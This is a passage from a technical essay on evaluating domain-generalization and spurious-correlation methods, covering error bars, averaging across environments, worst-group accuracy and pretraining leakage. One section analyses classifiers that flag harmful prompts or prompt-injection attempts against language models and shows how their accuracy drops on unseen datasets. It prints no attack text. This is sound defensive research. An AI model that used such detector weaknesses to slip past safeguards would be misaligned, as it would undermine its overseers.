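A mean and standard deviation describe a set of scores well if most of the scores lie near the mean. Hardly any do for ANDMask, whose error on the small-margin problem is 0.35 ± 0.22. The test data have shuffled spurious features, so errors can barely exceed 0.5. Numbers between 0 and 0.5 with a mean of 0.35 have a standard deviation of at most √(0.35 × 0.15), or 0.23, and reach it only when every number is either 0 or 0.5. The reported value is almost that large, so ANDMask must have nearly solved the problem in roughly 30% of the repetitions and done little better than chance in most of the others.

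The same interpretation also fits the other methods' results. Two successes in fifty would give ERM an error of 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.10, close to the reported 0.09. One success in fifty would give IRMv1 an error of 0.49 ± 0.07, exactly as reported.

Three repetitions could easily miss such a pattern. If a method succeeds 30% of the time, all three repetitions will fail 34% of the time. The paper would then report an error of 0.50 with almost no spread, and readers would conclude that the method never works. The formulas based on normal distributions are also unreliable for scores like these when n is small.

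It is better to plot every repetition and report the share that succeeded, using a threshold fixed in advance. Fifteen successes out of fifty would be a success rate of 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 44%. The plot also helps to diagnose the problem. A method that sometimes finds the invariant features may only need better initialisation or tuning, but one that always has an error of 0.35 probably relies on a mixture of features.

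### Why environments are not a random sample

Three test environments are too few to treat as repetitions too and compute an informative standard error across them. On HAC, ERM scored 75.9% on humans, 77.5% on animals and 53.4% on cartoons. The standard deviation across these scores is 13.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval for their mean runs from 35% to 102%, which includes impossible values above 100%.

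More environments would narrow the interval but would not be enough to make it meaningful. A standard error describes uncertainty about a population that was sampled at random, and humans, animals and cartoons are not a random sample of performers. Dong and colleagues limit their conclusions to the settings they tested. On Colored MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues chose the test environment to reverse the correlation, and a randomly chosen environment might not have done so.

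MOOSA beat ERM by 3.5, 1.2 and 1.4 points in the three environments. The mean lead is 2.8 times its standard error, short of the 4.30 times needed for significance in a t-test across the environments. More seeds could establish that MOOSA is better on these three environments, but not that it would be better on a fourth, such as puppets.

Synthetic problems are the exception. In the small-margin problem, each environment's spurious direction comes from a known distribution, so one can draw new environments in every repetition. The standard error then includes the variance from the choice of environments, and the result applies to all environments from that distribution. With natural data, one should report each environment separately and state that the error bars describe variation across repeated runs on those environments.

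### Spending a limited budget

The easiest way to run more repetitions with the same compute is to compare fewer methods. Fourteen methods with three repetitions each take 42 searches per test environment. The same 42 searches are enough to repeat ERM, the oracle baseline and one new method fourteen times each, which is enough to detect differences of about one standard deviation.

If repeating the search takes too much compute, Bouthillier and colleagues' results support running it once and randomising everything else. This is riskier on a shortcut benchmark, where the chosen setting can determine whether the model uses the shortcut. A compromise is to run five independent searches and train each chosen setting four times, with new seeds and splits. With 20 trials per search, this takes 115 training runs if the model selected in each search counts as the first of its four, compared with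 400 for twenty full repetitions. The four scores from one search all depend on the same chosen setting, so one should compute the standard error from the five per-search averages.

Some improvements take almost no extra effort. A larger test set reduces measurement noise without any additional training, and pairing the data samples and splits takes only careful bookkeeping. Researchers can also train models with 100 hyperparameter settings once, then repeatedly draw 20 of the settings at random and apply the selection rule to each draw. This shows how much the score depends on the hyperparameter draws, but it leaves out the variance from new data.

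A pilot of about five repetitions on a small dataset can show whether the scores have two peaks and give a first estimate of the standard deviation. Researchers can then use the formula for n to calculate the number of repetitions for the main experiment, preferably with a standard deviation somewhat larger than the estimate, since five runs can easily underestimate it. They should fix this number before they start, because adding runs until a difference becomes significant produces far more false positives than the nominal 5%.

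## Scoring and combining results across environments

Each repetition of the pipeline produces an accuracy for every method in every environment, and often for every group as well. Papers usually reduce these to one or two summary numbers. The four most common summaries measure different things.

| Score | Question it answers | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | How often are predictions right across these environments, weighted equally? | Scores vary much more in one environment or dataset than in the rest |
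| Worst-environment accuracy | How low does accuracy fall in any tested environment? | One environment is hard for every model |
| Worst-group accuracy | How low does accuracy fall for any combination of label and spurious feature? | The groups are small or do not match the shortcut |
| Gap closed | How much of ERM's avoidable error does the method remove? | ERM and the oracle baseline are nearly level |

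Worst-environment accuracy can be low for reasons unrelated to a shortcut. For example, even the oracle baseline does worst in the noisiest environment of the regression problem. A model that has learned nothing can also score higher than one that uses a shortcut. On Colored MNIST, a model that always gives the same answer has a worst-environment accuracy of 50%, compared with 10% for one that predicts from colour.

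A model that always predicts the same class has a worst-group accuracy of 0%, because it is wrong on every example of any other class. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of research on spurious correlations, describes worst-group accuracy as the most common measure of robustness to them and says it will be high if a model does not exploit spurious features. The second claim is true only if the task is otherwise easy. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) describes a large drop from average to worst-group accuracy as a strong indicator that a model relies on a shortcut. Looking for this drop is a reasonable first check, but it can also occur because some groups are harder than others, as in Animals vs. Plants.

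The worst group can also differ between methods. Suppose method A correctly classifies 70% of waterbirds on land and 85% of landbirds on water, while method B correctly classifies 80% and 72%. Their worst-group accuracies are close, at 70% and 72%, even though B is 10 points better on waterbirds on land and 13 points worse on landbirds on water. *Out of Spuriousity* therefore also reports minority-group accuracy, which always refers to the group with the fewest training examples.

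### Three misleading averages

Averages across environments can mislead, as results in the July 2020 preprint on DomainBed show. With training-environment validation, ERM's accuracies on Colored MNIST were 72.7%, 73.2% and, in the reversed environment, 10.0%. Their average, 52.0%, looks like guessing between two equally common classes. It is not the accuracy of any single model, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained separate models for each test environment. All nine methods averaged between 51.5% and 52.0%, and none scored above 10.5% in the reversed environment.

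The other two examples concern averages over all seven datasets. The middle column of the next table shows how ERM's accuracy changes when leave-one-environment-out selection replaces training-environment validation. The last column shows IRM's lead over ERM under oracle model selection. Both are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Change in ERM's accuracy | IRM's lead over ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | −17.8 | 11.7 |
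| Rotated MNIST | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| VLCS | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| PACS | −2.4 | −2.5 |
| OfficeHome | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Terra Incognita | −1.0 | −1.8 |
| DomainNet | −0.4 | −5.6 |
| Average of all seven | −3.2 | 0.1 |
| Average without Colored MNIST | −0.8 | −1.8 |

ERM's average falls from 67.0% to 63.8% under leave-one-environment-out selection, mostly because of Colored MNIST. That dataset accounts for 17.8 of the 22.4 points lost across the datasets, and its loss comes entirely from the two environments that do not test for the shortcut. The lower average is therefore weak evidence that leave-one-environment-out selection is worse in general.

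IRM's published average under oracle model selection is 69.2%, compared with 68.9% for ERM. (The lead is 0.1 in the table because the entries are rounded.) IRM leads only because it is 11.7 points ahead on Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, ERM leads by an average of 1.8 points. IRM's advantage on Colored MNIST comes almost entirely from the reversed environment, so one of the 31 test environments determines which method has the higher overall average. The results for each dataset are more informative than the average. IRM helped a great deal against a reversed correlation and lost accuracy on most other datasets, especially DomainNet.

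### Alternatives to a plain average

Ranking methods by their average score gives the most influence to datasets on which the methods' scores differ widely, and using the median reduces this influence. Bell and colleagues found that benchmarks can rank methods very differently. They summarise each method by its median worst-group accuracy across datasets and by its interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores. Group DRO and simple methods that reweight or resample the groups had high medians and small ranges.

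A median can hide the result that matters most. The median of IRM's leads on the seven datasets is −0.7 points, and it would be the same if IRM had led by one point on Colored MNIST instead of 11.7. Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven built to test for a shortcut, so it is better to average only over datasets with the same type of shift and to report results for correlation shift and diversity shift separately.

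Gap closed puts datasets on a common scale, but averaging the percentages can mislead when one of the gaps is very small. Suppose an oracle baseline scored 73.0% in every Colored MNIST environment, as the greyscale model did in the original test environment. With oracle model selection, IRM would close 57%, 300% and 82% of the gap in the three environments, an average of 146%. The 300% arises because ERM and the baseline differ by only 0.1 points in that environment. Calculating the percentage from the average accuracies instead gives 81%.

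### Test subsets on which better models do worse

Accuracy in a single environment is also an average over examples that may differ in important ways. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen and colleagues use a four-step procedure, OODSelect, to search for parts of a test set on which models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy.

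1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the training environments, with different architectures, pretraining and hyperparameters, and measure each model's ID accuracy.
2. Record whether each model is right on each test example.
3. Choose a subset size S, give every test example a weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise

   corr(ID accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ · (S − sum of the weights)²

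4. Repeat this for many values of S, and report the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

The correlation is across models, with accuracies on the probit scale. The second term keeps the total weight close to S. Salaudeen and colleagues use 60% of the models to choose the examples and 20% to choose the search settings, and report the correlation on the remaining 20%.

The table shows the largest subset for each dataset. The last column is a control using the same number of examples, chosen because the models misclassify them most often.

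| Dataset | Test examples | Largest subset | Correlation, full test set | Correlation, subset | Correlation, hardest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.54 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.23 |
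| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | 0.92 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.22 |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.19 |

The correlation can be negative on most of the X-rays and still positive overall. If a more accurate model loses one point on 77% of the images and gains ten on the other 23%, its overall accuracy rises by 1.5 points.

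Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the new data. This is too strong for the largest subsets, where a correlation of −0.46 means that in-distribution accuracy explains about a fifth of the variation in accuracy on the subset. The best model will tend to do badly there but need not be the worst. The claim fits smaller subsets better, such as one of 40,000 X-rays where the correlation is −0.97 and the order of the models is almost reversed.

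On the X-rays, CivilComments and both Camelyon17 hospitals, the control shows that OODSelect does more than pick hard examples. On VLCS and Terra Incognita, the difference between the last two columns is within the noise, but it is clear for smaller subsets. For example, the correlations with 1,000 Terra Incognita images are −0.77 and −0.24.

Salaudeen and colleagues describe the control's correlations as near zero, but they reach −0.44 for 7,500 X-rays and −0.51 for 500 images from hospital 5. Many of the small control sets have a correlation of exactly 0.00, presumably because every model is wrong on every example, which leaves no variation to correlate. The control also can't fully separate difficulty from shortcuts, because examples where a shortcut misleads most models are also hard examples.

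### Would the search find a subset in any dataset?

A search over tens of thousands of examples could find some that the weaker models happened to get right, even if no shortcut existed. Testing on held-out models is the best way to check for this, because an accidental pattern should disappear in models that were not used in the search.

The held-out models could resemble the others too closely, as a ResNet-152 resembles a ResNet-50, so Salaudeen and colleagues repeated the analysis with no architecture family in both sets. The correlations became weaker, but the conclusions did not change. Independent searches for subsets of different sizes also found more of the same images than chance would predict. The search worked less well on some datasets, and on PACS it found only 250 images.

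A few outlying models could also produce a negative correlation. To rule this out, Salaudeen and colleagues calculated rank correlations, and they report the same conclusions. This holds for the X-rays (−0.32 on the largest subset), CivilComments, VLCS and Terra Incognita. But the rank correlations on the largest subsets are positive for hospital 5 (0.28) and PACS (0.35), so the evidence for those two subsets is weak.

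Wrong test labels are another possible explanation, because a better model is more likely to predict the true class of a mislabelled example and be marked wrong. In a two-class problem where models are equally accurate on correctly and wrongly labelled examples, wrong labels reverse the order of the models only if they affect more than half of the subset. For the largest X-ray subset, that would be over 27,500 mislabelled images, or 38% of the test set, which is hard to believe. This explanation is more plausible for the 250 images from PACS.

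Salaudeen and colleagues held out models but not examples. Their results show that better models do worse on these particular X-rays, but don't yet show that they would do worse on new X-rays of some recognisable kind. The selected X-rays differ somewhat from the full test set. For example, 68% of them have the label "Pleural Other", which refers to the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% of the full set. A stronger test would use half of the examples to find a description of the subset, then check the correlation on examples in the other half that fit the description.

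Salaudeen and colleagues recommend using large subsets of this kind as evaluation targets, and they have released theirs. However, a new method with mediocre ID accuracy may score well on such a subset only because the search selected for examples that mediocre models get right. Researchers should therefore compare the method with ERM models of similar ID accuracy and also report its accuracy on the full test set.

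### Locating the cause of an error

Two models can have the same test error for different reasons. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, divide a network into the features it computes and the final layer that turns them into a prediction. They then measure four errors:

E₀ = the model's error in the training environments

E₁ = the test error after refitting the final layer on the test environments

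E₂ = the test error after refitting the final layer on the training and test environments together

E₃ = the test error of the original model

The test error is the sum of four components:

E₃ = E₀ + (E₁ − E₀) + (E₂ − E₁) + (E₃ − E₂)

E₀ is large if the model has not learned the training task. E₁ − E₀ is large if the features lack information that the test environment requires. E₂ − E₁ is large if the features contain this information but no single final layer can use it in every environment. E₃ − E₂ is large if such a layer exists but training did not find it.

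Two idealised networks trained on the usual Colored MNIST environments, with 90% and 80% colour agreement, illustrate the difference. Both predict from colour alone, but one has only colour features, while the other also has shape features that its final layer does not use. The table gives the components in percentage points, with environments weighted equally.

| Features | Test colours | E₀ | E₁ − E₀ | E₂ − E₁ | E₃ − E₂ | Test error |
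|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | Shuffled | 15 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Colour and shape | Shuffled | 15 | 10 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Colour only | Reversed | 15 | −5 | 80 | 0 | 90 |
| Colour and shape | Reversed | 15 | −5 | 15 | 65 | 90 |

With shuffled colours, the decomposition shows that the first network needs better features, while the second mainly needs a better final layer. The decomposition is harder to interpret with reversed colours, because a final layer refitted on the test environment can learn the opposite colour rule and reach 10% error. This hides the fact that the first network has no information about shape. A shuffled test split is therefore better for this diagnosis.

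Galstyan and colleagues found different causes of error on two datasets. On their version of Colored MNIST, where each environment has its own colours for the digits, most methods learned features that contained enough information to classify images from a new environment. The error arose because the features were inconsistent between environments or because the final layer was unsuitable. On Camelyon17, information missing from the features was the largest component of the error for the models that performed well.

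They then tried training only the final layer on Camelyon17, using fixed features from a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels. ERM's error in the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. The two networks also had different architectures, so fixing the features may not explain the whole improvement.

The decomposition requires labelled data from the environment under study, so it should be used for diagnosis and not for model selection. Its components are also estimates. In the validation hospital, E₂ was 12.3% for the fixed features, yet one ERM model using them had an error of 9.7%. Galstyan and colleagues attribute such cases to imperfect refitting, so small components should be given little weight.

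### Noise in worst-group accuracy

The smallest group, which has the noisiest accuracy estimate, often determines worst-group accuracy. Suppose a group has 50 test examples and a model's true accuracy on it is 80%. The measured accuracy then has a binomial standard deviation of 5.7 points and falls between 68% and 90% about 97% of the time.

Taking the minimum over groups biases the score downward. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of four groups with 50 examples each, the lowest of the four measured accuracies will average about 74%, which can make one group look weaker than the others when none is. With 1,000 examples per group, the average minimum is about 79%. One way to avoid the bias is to identify the worst group on half of the test data and measure its accuracy on the other half.

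Small groups also make comparisons between methods unreliable. If method A is right on 43 of a group's 50 examples and method B on 40, A leads by six points because of three examples. Suppose A alone is right on five examples and B alone on two. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven among those seven examples would occur 45% of the time. With separate test samples, it would take about 900 examples per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true accuracies of 80% and 85%. Testing both methods on the same examples usually reduces this number.

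New training seeds do not remove the noise from having few test examples in a group, so a paper should report how many each group has alongside the standard error.

The worst-group score also depends on whether averaging over repetitions comes before or after finding the worst group. Suppose a method scores 90% and 50% on two groups in one repetition, then 50% and 90% in the next. Averaging first gives 70% for both groups and hides the 50% scores. Finding the worst group within each repetition and then averaging gives 50%, which better reflects what a user of any one trained model would experience.

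### The form of a results table

A results table should have one column per environment and give worst-group accuracy for at least the environment that breaks the correlation. The rows should include the methods, ERM, the oracle baseline, the pure-shortcut reference and a model that always gives the same answer. The table should report gap closed only where ERM and the oracle baseline clearly differ. A final column can give an average if the caption lists what it covers. The caption should also state the selection rule, the number of repetitions, the meaning of the ± sign and the size of the smallest test group.

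The table below uses part of this format for the preprint's Colored MNIST results under oracle model selection, with standard errors over three repetitions. The shape-only model replaces an oracle baseline, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not train.

| Model | 90% agreement | 80% agreement | 10% agreement | Worst group at 10% | Gap closed at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only (calculated) | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 100% |
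| Same answer every time (calculated) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 44% |
| ERM | 72.3% ± 0.6 | 73.1% ± 0.3 | 30.0% ± 0.3 | not reported | 0% |
| IRM | 72.7% ± 0.1 | 72.8% ± 0.3 | 65.2% ± 0.8 | not reported | 78% |
| MMD | 67.3% ± 2.6 | 72.8% ± 0.3 | 50.2% ± 0.3 | not reported | 45% |

MMD appears to remove almost half of the error caused by the shortcut, but a model that always gives the same answer would do about as well. The missing column, worst-group accuracy, would show whether MMD's models had learned anything in that environment. It would be close to 0% if they had learned nothing and about 46% if they followed shape on some images and colour on the rest.

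## Applying the protocol to pretrained models and language-model classifiers

The networks in the Colored MNIST experiments start from random weights, so the reversed colours at test time are new to them. Most models now start from weights that someone else trained on millions of photographs or on much of the web. Pretraining undermines three parts of the protocol: the test environment may not be new to the model, nobody can list the spurious features it has learned, and repeating pretraining to estimate variance takes too much compute.

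### Test environments that resemble the pretraining data

DomainBed's larger networks start from weights trained to classify the labelled photographs in ImageNet. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) looked for leakage from these weights by comparing two ways of training on the same environments. Fine-tuning updates the whole network, whereas linear probing keeps the pretrained features fixed and updates only the last layer. With enough training data, fine-tuning should normally perform better.

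| Pretraining | Test environment | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ImageNet labels | PACS, photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| With ImageNet labels | PACS, sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| With ImageNet labels | OfficeHome, average | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| Without labels (MoCo-v2) | OfficeHome, average | 43.4% | 57.3% |

Linear probing compared best with fine-tuning in environments that resemble ImageNet. This is good evidence that high accuracy on the PACS photographs depends little on what the network learned from the training environments. Yu and colleagues recommend starting from random weights or from weights produced by self-supervised pretraining, which uses unlabelled images.

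The evidence for self-supervised weights is weaker. With these weights, linear probing may score lower than fine-tuning only because the features do not suit a linear classifier. With SimCLR-v2, another self-supervised method, linear probing scored 7.5% on OfficeHome and fine-tuning scored 53.8%. That difference is weak evidence about whether pretraining included similar images.

Yu and colleagues also ranked ten training methods using each kind of starting weights. The ranking from supervised weights had a correlation of 0.26 with the ranking from random weights, while two rankings from self-supervised weights had correlations of 0.58 and 0.60 with it. With only ten methods, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so these results support the recommendation but are not conclusive. Training from random weights avoids the problem, but of the datasets in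 the study, only DomainNet and NICO++ are large enough for it.

Their other recommendation concerns oracle model selection. They trained on three NICO++ environments and tested on three others. Choosing hyperparameters on test data, separately for each test environment, raised average accuracy by 1.26 points compared with choosing them on held-out training data. When they chose one setting for all three test environments, the advantage fell to 0.72 points. Across four such experiments, it fell by between 35% and 79%.

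Some reduction was inevitable because one shared setting cannot beat the best setting for each environment. The method would help less on a shortcut benchmark whose test environments all break the correlation in the same way, because one setting could then suit them all.

### Filtering web-scale training data

A model such as CLIP learns to match images from the web with their captions and has seen drawings and paintings as well as photographs, so changing the pretraining method does not solve the problem. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, instead removed a whole style of image from the training data.

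1. They labelled 19,000 images from LAION, a web-scale collection, and 12,000 from standard test sets as natural, ambiguous or renditions, which include sketches, paintings and graphics.
2. They trained classifiers on some of these labels and applied them to 200 million LAION images. They set the confidence threshold so that 98% of the validation images classified as natural really were natural.
3. They trained CLIP from scratch on the 57 million images that passed, and on other sets of the same size for comparison.
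4. They removed images of the wrong style from the test sets too.

| Training images (57 million in each set) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, but accuracy on natural images rose slightly, so the filtered model was not worse in general. The ratio between the two models' accuracies on renditions stayed about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so the result is unlikely to be specific to one training-set size.

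Deleting near-copies of the test images does not remove all renditions from the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues examined an earlier dataset from which researchers had removed images similar to those in several test sets, and found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions. If their own filter is as precise on LAION as on validation data (98%), about 1.1 million of the 57 million images it kept are not natural, and accuracy after training on no renditions at all could be lower still.

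This experiment restores diversity shift. Restoring correlation shift would require filtering the pretraining data by the combination of label and spurious feature, for example by removing most pictures of cows that are not on grass. That takes a classifier for every suspected shortcut and a new pretraining run for every correlation strength. Even with a small version of CLIP, each training run took several days on four or eight GPUs.

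Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, offer a less resource-intensive test that divides the test data and leaves the training data unchanged. Before fine-tuning, they measure how similar CLIP's representation of each test image is to its representation of the correct label. They discard images with a similarity below 0.15, where many labels are wrong, or above 0.4, where the image often contains the label as text. They classify the remaining images as well aligned if their similarity is above 0.21 and poorly aligned if it is below.

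| Model | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood, the best single method | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Trained on all environments, including the test one | 91.0% | 75.8% |

If we take the last row as the upper bound, CLIPood closed 68% of the gap on well-aligned images and 35% on the others. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit what pretraining already provides. The difference in gap closed is better evidence for this than CLIPood's 28-point fall in accuracy, because poorly aligned images are also harder in other ways. For instance, the object tends to be small. Even the model trained on the test environment did 15 points worse on these images.

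### Leaving out whole datasets of prompts

Developers use classifiers to flag prompts that ask a language model for harmful content or try to override its instructions. They usually train these classifiers on a mixture of public datasets and test them on a random part of the same mixture. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested whether the results hold for datasets the classifier has not seen.

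The study combines 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. Each prompt goes through a language model, and the classifier receives the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) at the end of the user's message. The main classifier is a logistic regression, which gives each activation a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. After merging two closely related datasets, Fomin trained the classifier 17 times, each time leaving out one dataset and testing on it. Fomin used the same scheme as leave-one-environment-out selection, but to score the classifier rather than to choose its settings.

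The main measure is AUC (called AUROC in the intensive-care study), which is how often the classifier scores a malicious prompt above a benign one. The table compares AUC under random five-fold cross-validation with AUC under leave-one-dataset-out testing.

| Language model | Random folds | Dataset left out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 0.079 |
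| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 0.153 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 0.169 |

For Llama, the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 1 in 250 to 1 in 11. Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the printed scores for the smallest model differ by 16.9. Accuracy dropped by 1.2 to 25.4 points on the six datasets with official test splits.

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so recognising the dataset often reveals the label. Suppose a classifier identified the dataset perfectly and scored each prompt by the share of malicious prompts in that dataset. On a random split, it would reach an AUC of 0.97 and an accuracy of 90% without distinguishing malicious from benign prompts within any dataset. Real activations nearly make this possible, since a logistic regression trained on them identified the correct dataset 89% of the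 time.

Accuracy was also lower on the four mixed datasets with official test splits when the classifier had not trained on the dataset, by 25.4, 18.0, 2.5 and 1.2 points, so single-class datasets do not explain the whole problem. Malicious and benign prompts within one dataset can differ in wording or format for reasons specific to that dataset.

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports a similar drop for a different kind of classifier, from 100% accuracy on a random split to 75.5% on a split in which most malicious test prompts belong to types withheld from training. The prompts come from shared templates, and 70% of the test prompts in the random split begin with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

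### Coefficient retention and the attempted remedies

To find features that depend on particular datasets, Fomin first converted the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses them as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given prompt. These features are easier to interpret than raw activations. The retention of feature j is

r_j = min_i ( w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w_j )

where w_j is the feature's weight in the classifier trained on all datasets, and w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is left out. If a weight of 2.0 stays above 1.8 in every fold except one, where it drops to 0.06, retention is 0.03. A negative value means that the weight changed sign.

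Of the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama classifier, 14 (28%) counted as shortcuts with a cut-off of 0.5. The share was 44% for Gemma. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, the share ranges from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with 0.7.

Low retention shows that a weight depends on one dataset, but the feature may still be genuine. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of malicious prompt, a feature that correctly detects it will lose its weight when that dataset is missing. Weight can also move between two similar features without changing any prediction. Removing all 14 features changed the average AUC on the mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that these features cause the gap.

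Seven attempts to close the gap had little effect:

| Remedy | Change with the dataset left out (points) |
|---|---|
| Training the network to hide the dataset (DANN) | +0.4 |
| Removing 16 directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting examples by inverse dataset size | −1.0 |
| The same, with the square root of the size | −0.5 |
| Balancing categories of prompt | −0.8 |
| Balancing the classes | 0.0 or −0.1 |
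| Zeroing the shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

These changes appear to be in average accuracy, so we cannot compare them directly with the 8.4-point gap in AUC. They are small next to an average accuracy of 82%. Removing the directions that identify the dataset did more harm than removing random ones, which changed the average by 0.02 points. Fomin takes this to suggest that the activations encode dataset identity and maliciousness partly in the same directions. The list does not include IRM, VREx or group DRO, and the hyperparameter search was limited, so the experiment does not rule out that invariance methods could solve the problem.

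### How the prompt study meets the protocol

**Environments.** Leaving out a dataset changes both what the prompts look like and how their format relates to the label. Enron contains 10,000 benign emails, and LLMail almost as many malicious ones. A classifier trained without LLMail still sees many benign emails, so it may learn to associate the email format with benign prompts. Its accuracy was 71% on LLMail and 83% on Enron, compared with over 99% on a set of ordinary instructions.

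Other datasets are less independent. About 10% of prompts, all of them benign, have an exact copy in another dataset. When Fomin left out both datasets of harmful requests together instead of one at a time, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%. Leaving a dataset out of the classifier's training also does not remove it from the language model's pretraining data, which may well have included public datasets.

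There is no oracle baseline, which would be a classifier trained on data with randomised spurious features, because nobody can shuffle dataset identity across prompts. We therefore do not know how much of the lost accuracy was avoidable. The 43% accuracy on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, could reflect a shortcut, unusually difficult prompts, or a different definition of "malicious". One substitute would be to have a language model rewrite all prompts in a common style and train the oracle on the results. We could then test whether the dataset classifier can still identify which dataset each rewritten prompt came from. This would take 105,000 rewrites, and people would have to check a sample to make sure the labels still applied.

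AUC is undefined for a dataset with only one class, and accuracy is easy to misread because a classifier that flagged everything would score 100% on six of these datasets and 0% on the other five. Fomin therefore pools the scores from all 17 classifiers and computes one AUC. But if one classifier generally scores prompts higher than another, the pooled AUC falls even when each ranks its own prompts well. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, so part of the 8.4-point drop may come from differences in scale. AUC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994 on the six mixed datasets, where it can be computed separately.

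A deployed classifier needs a threshold that works on new data, so differences in scale matter too. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes another evaluation that uses leave-one-dataset-out testing to measure whether thresholds transfer. Reporting each dataset's detection rate or false alarm rate at one threshold, fixed on the training datasets, would separate poor threshold transfer from poor ranking.

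For the main Llama results, Fomin used the final layer by default, although another layer did half a point better. For the other models, Fomin used the layer and token position with the highest accuracy on the left-out datasets. This is oracle model selection, so the true gaps for those models are probably somewhat larger. To avoid this, one could leave out two datasets at a time, using one to choose the layer and the other to test. Seventeen datasets form 136 pairs, so each candidate layer would need 136 logistic regression fits, each taking only minutes.

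Rerunning the code gives the same answer because the list of datasets determines the folds and the logistic regression always reaches the same solution on the same data. The results still depend on which test prompts and datasets were used. The published 95% interval for the AUC of 0.912, from 0.911 to 0.915, covers only the sampling of test prompts. Average accuracy over the 17 datasets is 80.6%, with a standard deviation of 16 points between datasets. If the datasets were a random sample, the 95% interval for that average would be 72% to 89%.

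Refitting the classifiers on 50 resampled versions of the data would take 850 fits and would measure some of the missing variance. The language model is a larger source of variance. On InjecAgent, a dataset of tasks for AI agents, the classifier detected 98.9% of malicious prompts with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B. Comparing several language models is the only practical substitute for repeating pretraining, but it cannot isolate the effect of chance because the models also differ in size and training data.

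### Finding the spurious correlations first

In the prompt study, the suspected shortcut was easy to name. For a general vision-language model, which answers questions about images, nobody knows in advance which of the many possible correlations matter. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore started from errors and looked for the correlations behind them.

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and collected 11,225 wrong answers.
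2. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious correlation and proposed the features responsible. Human annotators accepted 194.
3. For each one, an image generator produced ten pictures with the spurious feature and ten without it. The correct answer was the same for all twenty. If the question was about the weather, for instance, every picture would be sunny, but only half would contain an umbrella.
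4. They kept the 124 cases in which the spurious feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

The counterfactual pictures are the most useful part of this procedure because they change the suspected feature directly, as randomising colour does for digits. But with only ten pictures of each kind, a feature with no effect would produce a difference of at least 30 points by chance in 13% of cases, if the model was right half the time. At least one of three independent models would pass 34% of the time. Since 64% of the candidates passed, many of the effects must be real, but some of the 124 are probably due to chance. New pictures for all of them would cost about $200 and show which effects persist.

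Yang and colleagues tested 15 models released in 2025 or earlier. The best score on the 124 original questions was 35.0%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The best score on the generated pictures with the spurious feature was 50.5%. The models scored between 68% and 85% on randomly chosen questions from the same sources.

The scores below chance don't by themselves show that the models used a shortcut. The original questions are ones that GPT-4o got wrong, and similar models tend to make similar mistakes, so low scores were likely anyway. Accuracy on the generated pictures without the spurious feature would be a better control than accuracy on randomly chosen questions, which differ in many ways besides that feature.

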